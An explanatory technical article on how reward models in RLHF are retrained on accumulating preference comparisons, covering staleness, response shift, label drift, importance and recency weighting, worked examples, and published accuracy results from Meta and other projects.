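# Old preference comparisons in reward-model training: staleness, importance weighting and recency weighting

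## How reward models are retrained in rounds, and what makes a comparison stale

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Most people cannot write down a formula for a good answer, but they can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Developers therefore collect many of these choices, train a second model, called the reward model, to predict them, and use it to score the language model's answers during further training. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides the method into three steps (collecting feedback, fitting the reward model, and optimising the language model against it) and adds that in practice developers repeat them.

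Preference judgements accumulate with each round of retraining. After a few rounds, most of them are about answers from versions of the language model that have since been replaced. Developers then have to decide whether to train the next reward model on all of the judgements, only the newest, or all of them with less weight on the older ones.

### The first round

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. RLHF usually starts from the SFT policy, a language model given supervised fine-tuning on examples of good answers but not yet trained with a reward model. In the first round, the SFT policy writes two responses to each prompt in a large set, and an annotator marks the better one. The prompt, the two responses and the annotator's label form one comparison.

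A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward. To connect rewards with labels, developers commonly rely on the Bradley-Terry model. This is the assumption that the probability of preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(A) − r(B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function. Two responses with equal rewards each have an even chance of winning, while a gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring one a 73% chance and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ( r(chosen) − r(rejected) ), averaged over the comparisons. For a single comparison, the loss is 0.05 if the chosen response scores 3 points above the rejected one, 0.69 if they score the same,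 and 3.05 if it scores 3 points below. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change these probabilities or the loss, so a reward has meaning only relative to other rewards.

The round ends with reinforcement learning, which makes high-reward responses more probable under the policy. Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty for moving too far from the SFT policy, measured by the KL divergence. To compute it, they sample responses from the new policy, divide each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the SFT policy, and average the natural logarithms of these ratios. The divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the two policies are identical. At 2 nats, the new policy's responses are typically about seven times as probable under it as under the SFT policy. According to Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) in *Learning to summarize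 from human feedback*, the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model trained.

Without some such limit, training tends to end in overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the outputs stalls or falls. Measuring true quality at every stage would require many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the annotators with a gold reward model, a large reward model whose scores are treated as the truth in an experiment. Their gold model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled comparisons for training much smaller reward models, and they could then check each policy against both the learned and gold scores. This set-up is still standard. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling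 laws for reward optimization*, use a gold model with 70 billion parameters and treat the KL divergence as a budget set according to the number of comparisons available. However, a gold reward model's preferences never change, which matters when an experiment concerns old labels.

### The second round, and the pile that follows

Overoptimisation is also the reason for a second round. As the policy moves away from the SFT policy, the reward model has to score responses unlike any in its training data. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, says the mismatch is worst for high-reward responses, because the initial policy's outputs mostly earn low rewards and so provide few examples of very good answers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an early remedy, in which the researchers kept sampling from the changing policy, sent the new responses to annotators, and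 retrained the reward model on every label collected so far.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the modern procedure as an algorithm. A second round runs as follows:

1. The policy from round one writes two new responses to each prompt.
2. Annotators, or a gold reward model in their place, label the new pairs.
3. The developer combines the new comparisons with those from round one.
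4. A new reward model trains on the combined set, starting from the same base model as its predecessor did.
5. Reinforcement learning produces a new policy, which will write the responses for round three.

Step 3 matters because the new reward model in step 4 does not start from the old one. If developers leave the round-one comparisons out of the new training set, they lose what those comparisons taught, unless they carry it over another way, such as by averaging the old and new reward models.

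Comparisons accumulate quickly. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, an early project at the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) first collected 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from a model without RLHF training. They then added 52,000 from a system that generated several candidate answers (most often 16) and used an early reward model to select among them. The last 22,000 came from a succession of RLHF policies, which the team updated roughly weekly over about five weeks. Models without RLHF training therefore supplied 81% of the 118,000 comparisons in the final set. If the five weeks contributed equally, the last week supplied less than 4% of the total.

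*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that most of the comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, came from supervised policies, and only some from policies that had already been trained with a reward model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training for Meta's Llama 3 models. If each round added the same number of comparisons, five-sixths of those available in the sixth round would be from earlier rounds. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of a social chat model at Meta between January 2024 and September 2025. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats RLHF in production as a continuing process rather than an algorithm that developers run once.

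Staleness is a matter of degree, and even the newest comparisons are slightly stale. Those in round two, for example, come from the policy that round one produced, and reinforcement learning starts to change that policy as soon as the new reward model is ready.

Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. It replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability under a fixed reference policy, multiplied by a constant. Training raises this ratio for chosen responses relative to rejected ones. Old comparisons cause much the same problem for DPO as for a reward model, and several of the proposals for handling them were first worked out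 for DPO.

### Response shift and label drift

A comparison is stale if its responses are unlike the policy's current outputs or if its label no longer matches current judgement. The probability of obtaining a given comparison is the probability that the policy writes those two responses, multiplied by the probability that an annotator then prefers the one marked as chosen. Response shift is a change in the first probability, while judgements of any given pair stay the same. Label drift is a change in the second, because people would now judge the same pair differently.

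Response shift resembles what happens as students improve at a skill. Suppose a judge at a cookery school spends the autumn comparing cakes, most of them sunken or burnt. By spring every cake rises, and the cakes differ in flavour and texture. The judge's taste hasn't changed and the autumn verdicts are still correct, but they offer little help in choosing between two good cakes.

Label drift occurs, for example, when a newspaper revises its style guide. For years the editors preferred "chairman" to "chair", but now they prefer "chair". Reporters still write sentences of both kinds, so the old examples are as relevant as ever, but the editors' old verdicts on them are now wrong.

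Son, Bankes and colleagues study label drift in *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024). They call it preference drift and attribute it to new information, changes in the population that answers the questions, and social or cultural trends. The causes can be more mundane within a labelling project. Nie and colleagues at Meta changed the questions they gave annotators as the product gained features such as image generation and as they discovered particular failures. Bai and colleagues caution that their pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and that the quality of its work probably improved.

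People are inconsistent from one day to the next, so a reversed label is not always a sign of drift. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants judged identical pairs again after three days, with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. Setting ties aside, if each judgement independently matches a person's settled preference with a fixed probability, that probability would have to be about 80%. The sample is small and the task unusually personal, so the result may not apply to other kinds of labelling. Still, it suggests that if a third of a batch of year-old comparisons were reversed on relabelling, that alone would not show drift. A reversal rate clearly above the rate over a few days, or reversals mostly in one direction, would be evidence of drift.

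The Bradley-Terry model allows for inconsistent choices because it predicts probabilities. If people choose the same response in a pair 80% of the time, the reward gap is about 1.4. But the model doesn't account for time. Son and colleagues observe that a training method that ignores dates treats drift as extra noise and gives outdated labels the same weight as new ones.

Prompts can change as well. The Llama 3 team made its prompts more complex as the model improved, so that annotation would cover areas where the model still lagged. As with response shift, the old labels remain correct but concern easier material than the reward model now has to score.

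A comparison from the first round is as good as one from the last if the current policy might still write both responses and annotators would still judge them the same way. Asking annotators to judge old pairs again corrects label drift but not response shift. Sampling and labelling new responses corrects both, but takes as much work as collecting any other new data.

### One loss with a weight for every comparison

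Preference data is expensive. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert puts a smaller contract at about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over perhaps six weeks. Retraining on existing data requires no further payment to annotators, but Wolf and colleagues note that the compute needed to train the reward model on all the data grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Because an old comparison was expensive to label but may be partly out of date, developers have to decide how much influence it should have on the next reward model.

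A small change to the Bradley-Terry loss makes the question precise. Each comparison i receives a weight wᵢ, which is zero or positive:

Loss = − Σᵢ wᵢ · log σ( r(chosenᵢ) − r(rejectedᵢ) )

The usual ways of treating old comparisons are all choices of the weight w. A weight of 1 leaves a comparison at full strength, and a weight of 0 removes it. At a weight of 0.1, ten copies of a comparison count as much as one copy at full strength. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because doubling every weight doubles the loss without changing which reward model minimises it.

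| Treatment of old comparisons | Weight w | What determines the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1 | Nothing; all comparisons count equally |
| Keep only the latest round | 1 for the latest round, 0 for the rest | The round |
| Recency discount | γ^age, with γ between 0 and 1 | The date of the label |
| Importance weighting | Probability of the two responses under the current policy, divided by their probability under the policy that wrote them | The responses |
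| Mixing or selective replay | Probability that training draws the comparison | The developer's sampling rule |

A single project can use more than one row. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the reward model trains on all the preference data available at the time, but the DPO stage uses only the latest batches, so an old comparison has a weight of 1 in reward-model training and 0 in DPO.

Son and colleagues designed the recency discount for label drift. With γ = 0.9, a comparison ten time steps older than the newest has a weight of 0.35, regardless of its responses. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) apply importance weighting to reward models in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. An importance weight is the ratio of a comparison's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one, and does not depend on the comparison's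 age. If the current policy is half as likely as the old one to generate the chosen response and a third as likely to generate the rejected one, the weight is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The label's probability cancels out of the ratio because the derivation assumes that people would judge the pair the same way now as they did then. The weight can therefore correct for response shift but not for label drift.

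With sampling, each training set either includes a comparison or leaves it out, and the weight in the table is the average over many draws. One option that Wolf and colleagues examine keeps the training set at a constant size by taking a subset from every round. If the rounds are equally large and contribute equally, each comparison, old or new, has a 1/k chance of selection in round k. This saves computation but does not favour recent data. To favour recent data, the developer has to draw a larger fraction of the latest round than of earlier ones.

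## When old comparisons bias a reward model and when they only cost compute

Long before RLHF, statisticians studied when data need unequal weights, in work on covariate shift. In covariate shift, the inputs a model receives in use have a different distribution from its training inputs, but the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. For a reward model, the inputs are pairs of responses and the outputs are labels. Response shift is an example of covariate shift because the policy changes which pairs appear. Label drift is not, because it changes the relation between pairs and labels.

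Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, studied how to weight observations in maximum-likelihood fitting, which includes reward-model training with the Bradley-Terry loss. The best weights depend on whether the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation everywhere. Given enough data, a misspecified model does best when each observation is weighted by its importance weight, which is the density of its input in use divided by the density in training. A correctly specified model does best with equal weights. With a moderate amount of data, the best weights lie between the two.

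### Why equal weights can be safe

The structure of the Bradley-Terry loss explains this result. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove that the expected loss is a constant plus a weighted average of KL divergences, one for each pair of responses. Each divergence measures how far the reward model's predicted preference probability is from the true one, and its weight is proportional to how often the pair occurs in the data.

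If a single reward function predicts every pair correctly, it brings all the divergences to zero, their lowest possible value, and it still fits best if some of them count ten times as much. Old comparisons then cause no bias, meaning an error that remains however much data of the same kind developers collect. If no such function exists, fitting some pairs better means fitting others worse, and the proportions in the data determine the compromise.

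The guarantee applies only to pairs that occur in the data. A reward model can predict every stored comparison correctly and still score current outputs wrongly if no stored comparison contains similar outputs. Reweighting the stored comparisons cannot fix this lack of coverage.

Equal weights could be free of bias and still make poor use of the data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, show that they do not, at least for correctly specified models with a fixed number of parameters. Up to constant and logarithmic factors, the excess loss on the new distribution is at most

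D / n, where D = trace( I_use · I_train⁻¹ )

Here n is the number of training examples, and the two Fisher information matrices measure how precisely data from use and data from training would determine each parameter. D is large when the training data contain little information about the parameters that matter in use. Ge and colleagues also prove that no other method, including importance weighting, can beat this rate by more than a constant factor. They work through logistic regression as one case. A Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features, so the result applies directly to such reward models.

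It is less secure for nonparametric models, whose complexity grows with the data. Ge and colleagues cite earlier work in which unweighted fitting is provably suboptimal for one such class. A recent analysis of neural networks with several sources of data, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Neural Estimation for High-Dimensional Nonparametric Regression under Multisource Covariate Shift*, uses capped importance weights and finds that accuracy depends on a discounted count of the observations:

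N = Σⱼ nⱼ / ( (1 + sⱼ) · vⱼ )

Source j supplies nⱼ observations with noise variance vⱼ, and sⱼ measures how far its inputs have shifted from those in use. Suppose six rounds each supply 10,000 observations with a noise variance of 1, and s rises by 1 with each round of age, from 0 for the newest to 5 for the oldest. N is then 24,500. The five older rounds add 14,500 to the newest round's 10,000, and none of them reduces N. The theorem concerns numerical outcomes rather than preference labels, so the formula is only a guide for reward models. It does agree with the simpler theory that old data lose value as they age but don't become harmful, provided the true relation has stayed the same.

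### A worked example with length

Suppose annotators care only about a response's length, z, and the true reward is 2z − z². The reward rises from 0 at z = 0 to 1 at z = 1 and falls back to 0 at z = 2, so medium-length answers are best. An early policy writes short answers, so the old pairs compare z = 0 with z = 1, and the longer response wins with probability σ(1) = 0.731. The current policy writes longer answers, so the new pairs compare z = 1 with z = 2, and the longer response wins with probability σ(−1) = 0.269.

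Let the reward model be linear, r(z) = bz. In every pair, old or new, the longer response exceeds the shorter by one unit, so the model predicts the same probability, σ(b), that the longer one wins. The best fit sets σ(b) to the overall share of pairs that the longer response won. With three old pairs for every new one:

σ(b) = (3 × 0.731 + 1 × 0.269) / 4 = 0.616, which gives b = ln(0.616 / 0.384) = +0.47

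This slope has the wrong sign for current outputs. The reward model predicts that the longer response will win 62% of current pairs, but it wins only 27%. A policy trained on this reward would write longer and longer answers. The average loss on current pairs is 0.83, worse than the 0.69 from giving every response the same reward. Collecting a million times as many comparisons in the same proportions would leave the slope at +0.47.

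If each old pair has weight w instead of 1, the equation becomes σ(b) = (3w × 0.731 + 0.269) / (3w + 1):

| Weight of each old pair | Fitted slope b | Predicted chance that the longer response wins a current pair (true value 27%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.47 | 62% |
| 1/3 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | −0.51 | 38% |
| 0 | −1.00 | 27% |

The slope turns negative only when an old pair's weight falls below one third of a new pair's. At a weight of 0, the reward model is exactly right about current outputs, but it gives its highest reward to a response of length zero. A policy optimized far enough against it would produce responses shorter than the best length, and the developer would have to refit the model again.

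Adding a squared term removes the problem. With r(z) = bz + cz², the old pairs require r(1) − r(0) = b + c = 1, and the new pairs require r(2) − r(1) = b + 3c = −1. These equations give b = 2 and c = −1, which is the true reward. The model fits both batches exactly without weighting, whereas the new pairs alone would have determined only b + 3c.

In this version the old pairs do no harm, but they don't help with current outputs either. The model can set the two reward gaps independently, so only the new pairs affect the gap between z = 1 and z = 2. D in Ge and colleagues' formula is 4, so for judging current pairs, n comparisons are worth n/4 new ones, which is exactly how many new pairs the data contain. If the true reward and the reward model were both linear, D would be 1 and an old pair would be worth as much as a new one. With a correctly specified model, an old comparison can therefore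 be worth anything from nothing to as much as a new one for judging current outputs.

Label drift can produce the same overall share, but a more flexible reward model can't fix the problem. Suppose the policy has not changed and all the pairs compare z = 1 with z = 2. The longer response won 73% of the time under the old guidelines and wins 27% under the new ones, and three quarters of the labels are old. The overall share is again 62%. No function of the responses alone can match both sets of labels, even with a squared term or a billion more parameters. The developer has to reduce the weight of the old labels, replace them, or give the reward model the date or guideline version as an input.

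### The general argument

Ackermann and colleagues make the argument behind the linear example in general terms. Let θ_old be the parameters that minimise the expected loss on pairs from the SFT policy, and θ_now those that minimise it on pairs from the current policy. By definition, θ_old cannot do better than θ_now on current pairs:

L_now(θ_old) ≥ L_now(θ_now)

As developers collect more comparisons from the SFT policy, the fitted reward model approaches θ_old rather than θ_now. If the inequality is strict, the difference remains even with unlimited data. The error carries over into reinforcement learning, because the policy that maximizes reward under θ_old generally doesn't maximize it under θ_now. Importance weighting is a way to estimate θ_now from the old comparisons.

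The argument explicitly assumes that the reward model generally cannot represent the annotators' true reward. If it could, and the old pairs covered the current outputs, θ_old would predict current preferences as well as θ_now. The paper illustrates the argument with an extreme case of misspecification. Responses are points on a plane, the true reward has many peaks, and the reward model is a network with one hidden layer of four units. The model ranks responses accurately near the initial policy, but its accuracy falls quickly as the policy moves, and the true reward declines after an early improvement. This shows that the mechanism can operate, but a four-unit network is closer to the linear model of length than to a language model with billions of parameters.

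DPO has the same weakness. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has one adjustable parameter, which can raise the probability of A only by lowering that of B. Most of the comparisons are between A and C. Since A usually wins them, training raises the probability of A, and the policy comes to favour A over the better response B. Its average reward falls below that of the policy it started from, even though the comparisons are unlimited and follow the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. This happens because one kind of pair dominates the data, as early comparisons do in a store built up over several rounds.

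### How much easy old comparisons influence training

Even when old comparisons outnumber new ones, they may have little effect on the later stages of training if the reward model already ranks them correctly by a wide margin. The margin m is the reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. With the loss −log σ(m), a comparison changes the parameters in proportion to 1 − σ(m), which is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.119 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4. A comparison with a margin of 4 therefore has about one twenty-eighth of the influence of one with a margin of 0.

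Many old comparisons should be easy in this sense, because one of the two answers from an early policy was often plainly bad. Suppose five-sixths of the comparisons are old and have a margin of 4, while the new ones still have a margin of 0. The old comparisons then contribute 5 × 0.018 = 0.09 for every 0.5 from the new ones, or about 15% of the total.

Saturation does not limit the influence of old comparisons at first if the reward model starts afresh from the base model each round. Its margins are then near zero, so the old comparisons dominate until it has fitted them. Saturation also does not help with outdated labels. If drift has reversed a judgement that the reward model is otherwise confident about, the margin is −4 and the factor is 0.982, about 55 times the factor for a correct label on the same pair.

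The factor is also only part of the gradient. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of an update depends too on the distance between the two responses' representations, the lists of numbers from which the model's last layer computes the scores. Among pairs with nearly the same margin, updates were larger when the representations were further apart. A poor answer and a good one are probably further apart than two polished answers. If the distance were ten times as great for the old pairs in the calculation above, they would supply about 64% of the total instead of 15%. To correct for this effect, Xie and colleagues give pairs less weight as the distance grows, which improved results by more than 5% on the reasoning part of RewardBench, a test of reward models.

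Saturation does not protect a misspecified model either, because old comparisons stop influencing training only when the model can fit them along with the rest of the data. In the length example, the linear reward cannot give the old pairs a large positive margin without doing worse on the new ones. Training stops at a slope of +0.47, where the old pairs' net effect in favour of a higher slope balances the new pairs' effect in favour of a lower one.

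Old comparisons can also waste a reward model's capacity, meaning the range of patterns it can represent at once. The linear model has only one parameter, and fitting the old pairs uses it up, which is the same problem as misspecification. A model with spare capacity can fit the old pairs without getting worse on the new ones, so the old pairs only add processing time.

Training time can still add up, because a comparison takes about as much computation when its gradient is tiny as when it is large. If there are six rounds of equal size and each one retrains the reward model on all the comparisons so far, training processes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21 rounds' worth of data. Training on only the latest round each time would process 6.

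### Are large reward models misspecified in practice?

Ge and colleagues think large models are expressive enough to make most problems approximately well specified, but they offer this as motivation and do not test it. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, agree that extra parameters bring a model closer to the well-specified case. But they prove, for a family of methods that includes very flexible ones, that flexibility alone does not guarantee this. If the model cannot produce the true function, for instance because the function has jumps and the model can produce only smooth curves, the fit depends on the weights however large the sample.

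Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the optimistic view in *WorldPM*. They trained preference models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of forum answers, ranked by users' votes. On tests with deliberately flawed responses, such as answers with inserted errors or fluent answers to the wrong question, the loss fell steadily as the data grew. The larger models also became more neutral about style. The researchers suggest that the known vulnerabilities of reward models may come from too little training data. However, they found no improvement with scale on tests of subjective preference, which they attribute partly to the judges in those tests preferring certain styles.

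One source of misspecification remains however large the reward model is. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score, so it cannot represent cyclic preferences. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) points out that a group's averaged preferences can be cyclic even when each member's are consistent. Suppose one annotator ranks three responses X, Y, Z, another Y, Z, X, and the third Z, X, Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. If the old comparisons cover only X against Y and Y against Z, the best fit predicts that X beats Z 80% of the time, but X actually does so 33% of the time. Once comparisons of X and Z arrive, no reward model can fit all three pairs, and the proportions of old and new comparisons determine which pairs it gets wrong. The example does not show how often real preferences are cyclic enough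 to matter.

Large reward models are more often criticised for learning shortcuts. In preference datasets, long responses are more common among the chosen responses than the rejected ones (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026), so a model can learn to treat length as a sign of quality. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems, including one at the top of a leading benchmark. They compared how often each model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one when the correct answer was concise (171 words on average) and when it was padded to 477 words. Length affected all five models. An older model did no better than chance when the correct answer was concise, but favoured it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the data to remove the preference for length, instead scored correct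 answers lower for being long.

These errors do not show that the models could not represent the right preferences. If longer answers in the old data were usually better because they contained more, a reward based on length and a reward based on content fit that data almost equally well, and training may find the simpler one. Curation appears to have reversed the bias in the newer models, which also suggests that the data caused it. New comparisons that separate length from content would correct a model that can represent the difference, even with all the old comparisons still at full weight, but a model that cannot represent it would also need the comparisons to be weighted differently.

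Overoptimisation is weak evidence of misspecification for a similar reason. In the theoretical model of Aouad and colleagues, the gain in true reward can grow no faster than the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whatever method is used to learn from them. A policy optimised further than its data can support would therefore perform worse than expected even with a perfectly specified reward model. Their experiments fit this law well for reward models of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. However, the theory assumes that each response's reward is independent of every other's, which rules out much of the generalisation that real reward models rely on, so it probably overstates how much overoptimisation is due to a shortage of data.

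A large reward model may behave like a misspecified one even if some setting of its parameters would be exactly right, because training has to find that setting from limited and noisy data. Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008) describe the same difficulty in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*. They argue that a sufficiently complex model is not a practical substitute for weighting, because very complex models have very high variance and practitioners have to settle for simpler ones.

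They add that ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out portions of its training data, gives misleading results under covariate shift. In the length example, the linear model would pick the annotators' choice 62% of the time on a random held-out sample of the stored comparisons, which might satisfy a developer, but only 27% of the time on current pairs. To find out whether old comparisons are causing bias, the developer would have to train one reward model with them and one without, with the same new comparisons in both, and test the two on fresh pairs from the current policy.

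## Reward-model accuracy on earlier and later batches

Nie and colleagues, who developed Meta's social chat models, published the most direct measurement of how well old comparisons predict judgements of newer outputs. They trained a new reward model each month from September to December 2024, using all the comparisons available at the time. They then measured each model's accuracy on four dated batches of comparisons, including batches from before and after its training data ended.

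### Four reward models and four batches

Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher score to the response the annotator preferred. Guessing would give 0.5. All four models started from Llama 3.1 70B. The table shows their accuracy on "static" comparisons, in which annotators read a finished conversation and judged alternative final responses.

| Training data up to | 23 September batch | 18 October batch | 18 November batch | 29 December batch |
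|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 0.725 | 0.572 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| 18 October | 0.715 | 0.721 | 0.557 | 0.555 |
| 18 November | 0.732 | 0.743 | 0.725 | 0.619 |
| 29 December | 0.742 | 0.735 | 0.754 | 0.742 |

The September model predicted 72.5% of the judgements in its own batch but only 57.2% of those in the next, less than four weeks later. Its accuracy barely changed on later batches, and it did as well on the December batch as on the October one. Training on newer batches did not reduce accuracy on older ones, and the December model was slightly better than the September model on the September batch.

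Some batches may be harder than others, which would distort a comparison along a row. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) deals with this by comparing each model with one trained on data from the test period. Subtracting each score from that of the first model whose training data included the batch makes the same correction here. The average shortfall is 14.7 percentage points when a model's training data stop one batch short of the test batch, 17.7 when they stop two short and 16.7 when they stop three short. Most of the loss therefore appears at the first unseen batch.

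*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* reports that language models trained on text from one year did steadily worse on text from more distant years, especially later ones. If gradual change in the policy were the main cause of the accuracy losses at Meta, those losses should also have grown with time. Instead, accuracy dropped suddenly and then levelled off, which fits better with patterns peculiar to each batch. Nie and colleagues likewise conclude that the batches capture fairly distinct preferences, because new data did little to improve accuracy on old batches.

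The plateau is only approximate. Adding the October data did not improve accuracy on the December batch, but adding the November data raised it from 0.555 to 0.619, so training on the most recent batch helped a little on the next one. Accuracy also has little room to fall further once it reaches 0.57. If each test batch held 1,000 pairs, the standard error of such a score would be about 1.6 percentage points, so the differences between 0.572, 0.558 and 0.575 could be due to chance.

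Accuracy was lower on "interactive" comparisons, for which annotators chatted with a character and judged its responses turn by turn. The models scored between 0.61 and 0.67 on the newest batch in their training data, but between 0.50 and 0.55 on later batches, which is little better than guessing. Accuracy on old batches again held up, rising on the September batch from 0.608 for the September model to 0.644 for the December model.

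### What the matrix leaves open

The four models scored 0.725, 0.721, 0.725 and 0.742 on their newest static batches, so accuracy on the newest batch did not fall overall as old data accumulated. It should have fallen if old comparisons had seriously interfered with learning from new ones, as they did for the linear reward model in the length example. The result is as expected if a 70-billion-parameter model has enough capacity to fit all the batches at once.

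However, Nie and colleagues did not report a model trained without the old data. If a model trained on the December batch alone had scored 0.70 on that batch, the old comparisons would have been helping. If it had scored 0.76, they would have been reducing accuracy, and if it had scored 0.74, they would only have been adding to the compute used in training.

The matrix also cannot show why accuracy fell on unseen batches. The policy changed between batches, but the prompts, annotators and guidelines may have changed too. Not all of the responses came from the latest policy. The team drew some from a pool of models and produced others by prompting a model to rewrite a response in ways that experts had designed. A reward model could learn which kind of response usually wins in one batch and then be less accurate on the next because the mixture of responses is different.

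Nie and colleagues say the batches were compatible because they kept the annotation guidelines as consistent as possible. This is plausible, since contradictory labels on similar pairs would probably have lowered accuracy on at least some batches. However, they did not compare against annotators whose guidelines changed. Consistent guidelines also make label drift a less likely cause of the drop on unseen batches.

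Simple memorisation may also account for part of the gap. It is unclear from the description of the matrix whether the test pairs were held out of training. If some were not, models would have scored higher on batches they had trained on.

In another experiment at Meta, recent data also helped during reinforcement learning. Starting from the same model, the team ran reinforcement learning once with prompts from conversations with the latest model and once with prompts from conversations with earlier versions. In a test on users, the recent prompts increased engagement depth (the average amount of use among people who used the product at all) by 10.6% relative to the older prompts, and engagement breadth, which reflects how regularly people used it, by 1.6%.

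This test concerned the prompts used to train the policy, so it does not show that recent comparisons make a better reward model. In a chat product, a prompt includes the conversation so far, so old prompts contain replies from old models. Nie and colleagues found that a policy tends to copy the style of such replies. Even when they removed all emojis from the reward model's input so that it could not reward them, the policy's average number of emojis per response rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Old prompts could make a policy worse in this way even with a perfect reward model.

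### Newer pairs can be harder to judge

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which covers an earlier Meta project, gives a longer record of how comparisons change as a policy improves. It describes 14 weekly batches collected for the Llama 2 chat models, with 1,418,091 comparisons in total. The first batch contained 5,561 comparisons and the last 249,356, because the team added annotators and the annotators became faster. The last four weeks supplied 55% of the total, whereas most of the comparisons in the early Anthropic project came from the earliest models. The age of a set of comparisons therefore depends on how quickly collection grows as well as how long it lasts.

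Annotators on the Llama 2 project also recorded how much better the chosen response was. Over time, the share of pairs in which it was "significantly better" fell, while the share in which it was "negligibly better" or the annotator was unsure rose sharply. Touvron and colleagues explain that the improved models often produced two equally good answers. Fresh comparisons are more relevant to the current policy, but each label may therefore be less informative about which response is better.

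This change in the pairs lowers measured accuracy even if the reward model is no worse. On the helpfulness test set, the final helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs with a significantly better response, 67.5% of those with a better one, 60.9% of those with a slightly better one and 54.7% of those in the last category. At these rates, the model's accuracy would be 66.0% on a batch with equal numbers of each, but 61.7% on a batch with shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. A developer who saw this fall of about 4 points might wrongly conclude that the reward model had become stale.

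The team also asked annotators to start with fairly simple prompts and move on to more complex ones, so later batches differ from earlier ones in both prompts and responses.

Touvron and colleagues warn that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade if not exposed to this new sample distribution", and they recommend collecting new comparisons before each round of policy training. They cite earlier work for the warning. Their main accuracy results combine test pairs from all the batches, so they cannot show how fast accuracy fell on new outputs. The later Meta matrix supports the warning but cannot isolate the policy as the cause.

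### Accuracy on the current policy's outputs

To isolate response shift, an experiment has to keep the prompts and the judge the same. Razin, Wang and colleagues did this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), using a gold reward model as the only judge. They trained five reward models on the same prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. For some prompts, the training pair came from the policy they were about to improve, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. For the rest, they kept the dataset's original responses, which came from other models. They measured accuracy on both kinds of response.

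| Share of prompts with pairs from the policy | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| 25% | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 50% | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 75% | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 100% | 0.660 | 0.630 |

The reward model trained only on other models' responses was 17.5 percentage points less accurate on the policy's outputs than on UltraFeedback. The pairs of policy outputs were harder to rank, since even the model trained entirely on them reached an accuracy of only 0.660. The model trained on other models' responses scored 7.3 points lower than that on the same pairs, so response shift alone can substantially reduce accuracy. The corresponding loss on the next static batch at Meta was about twice as large, which suggests that more than the policy had changed, although the two projects differ too much for a firm conclusion.

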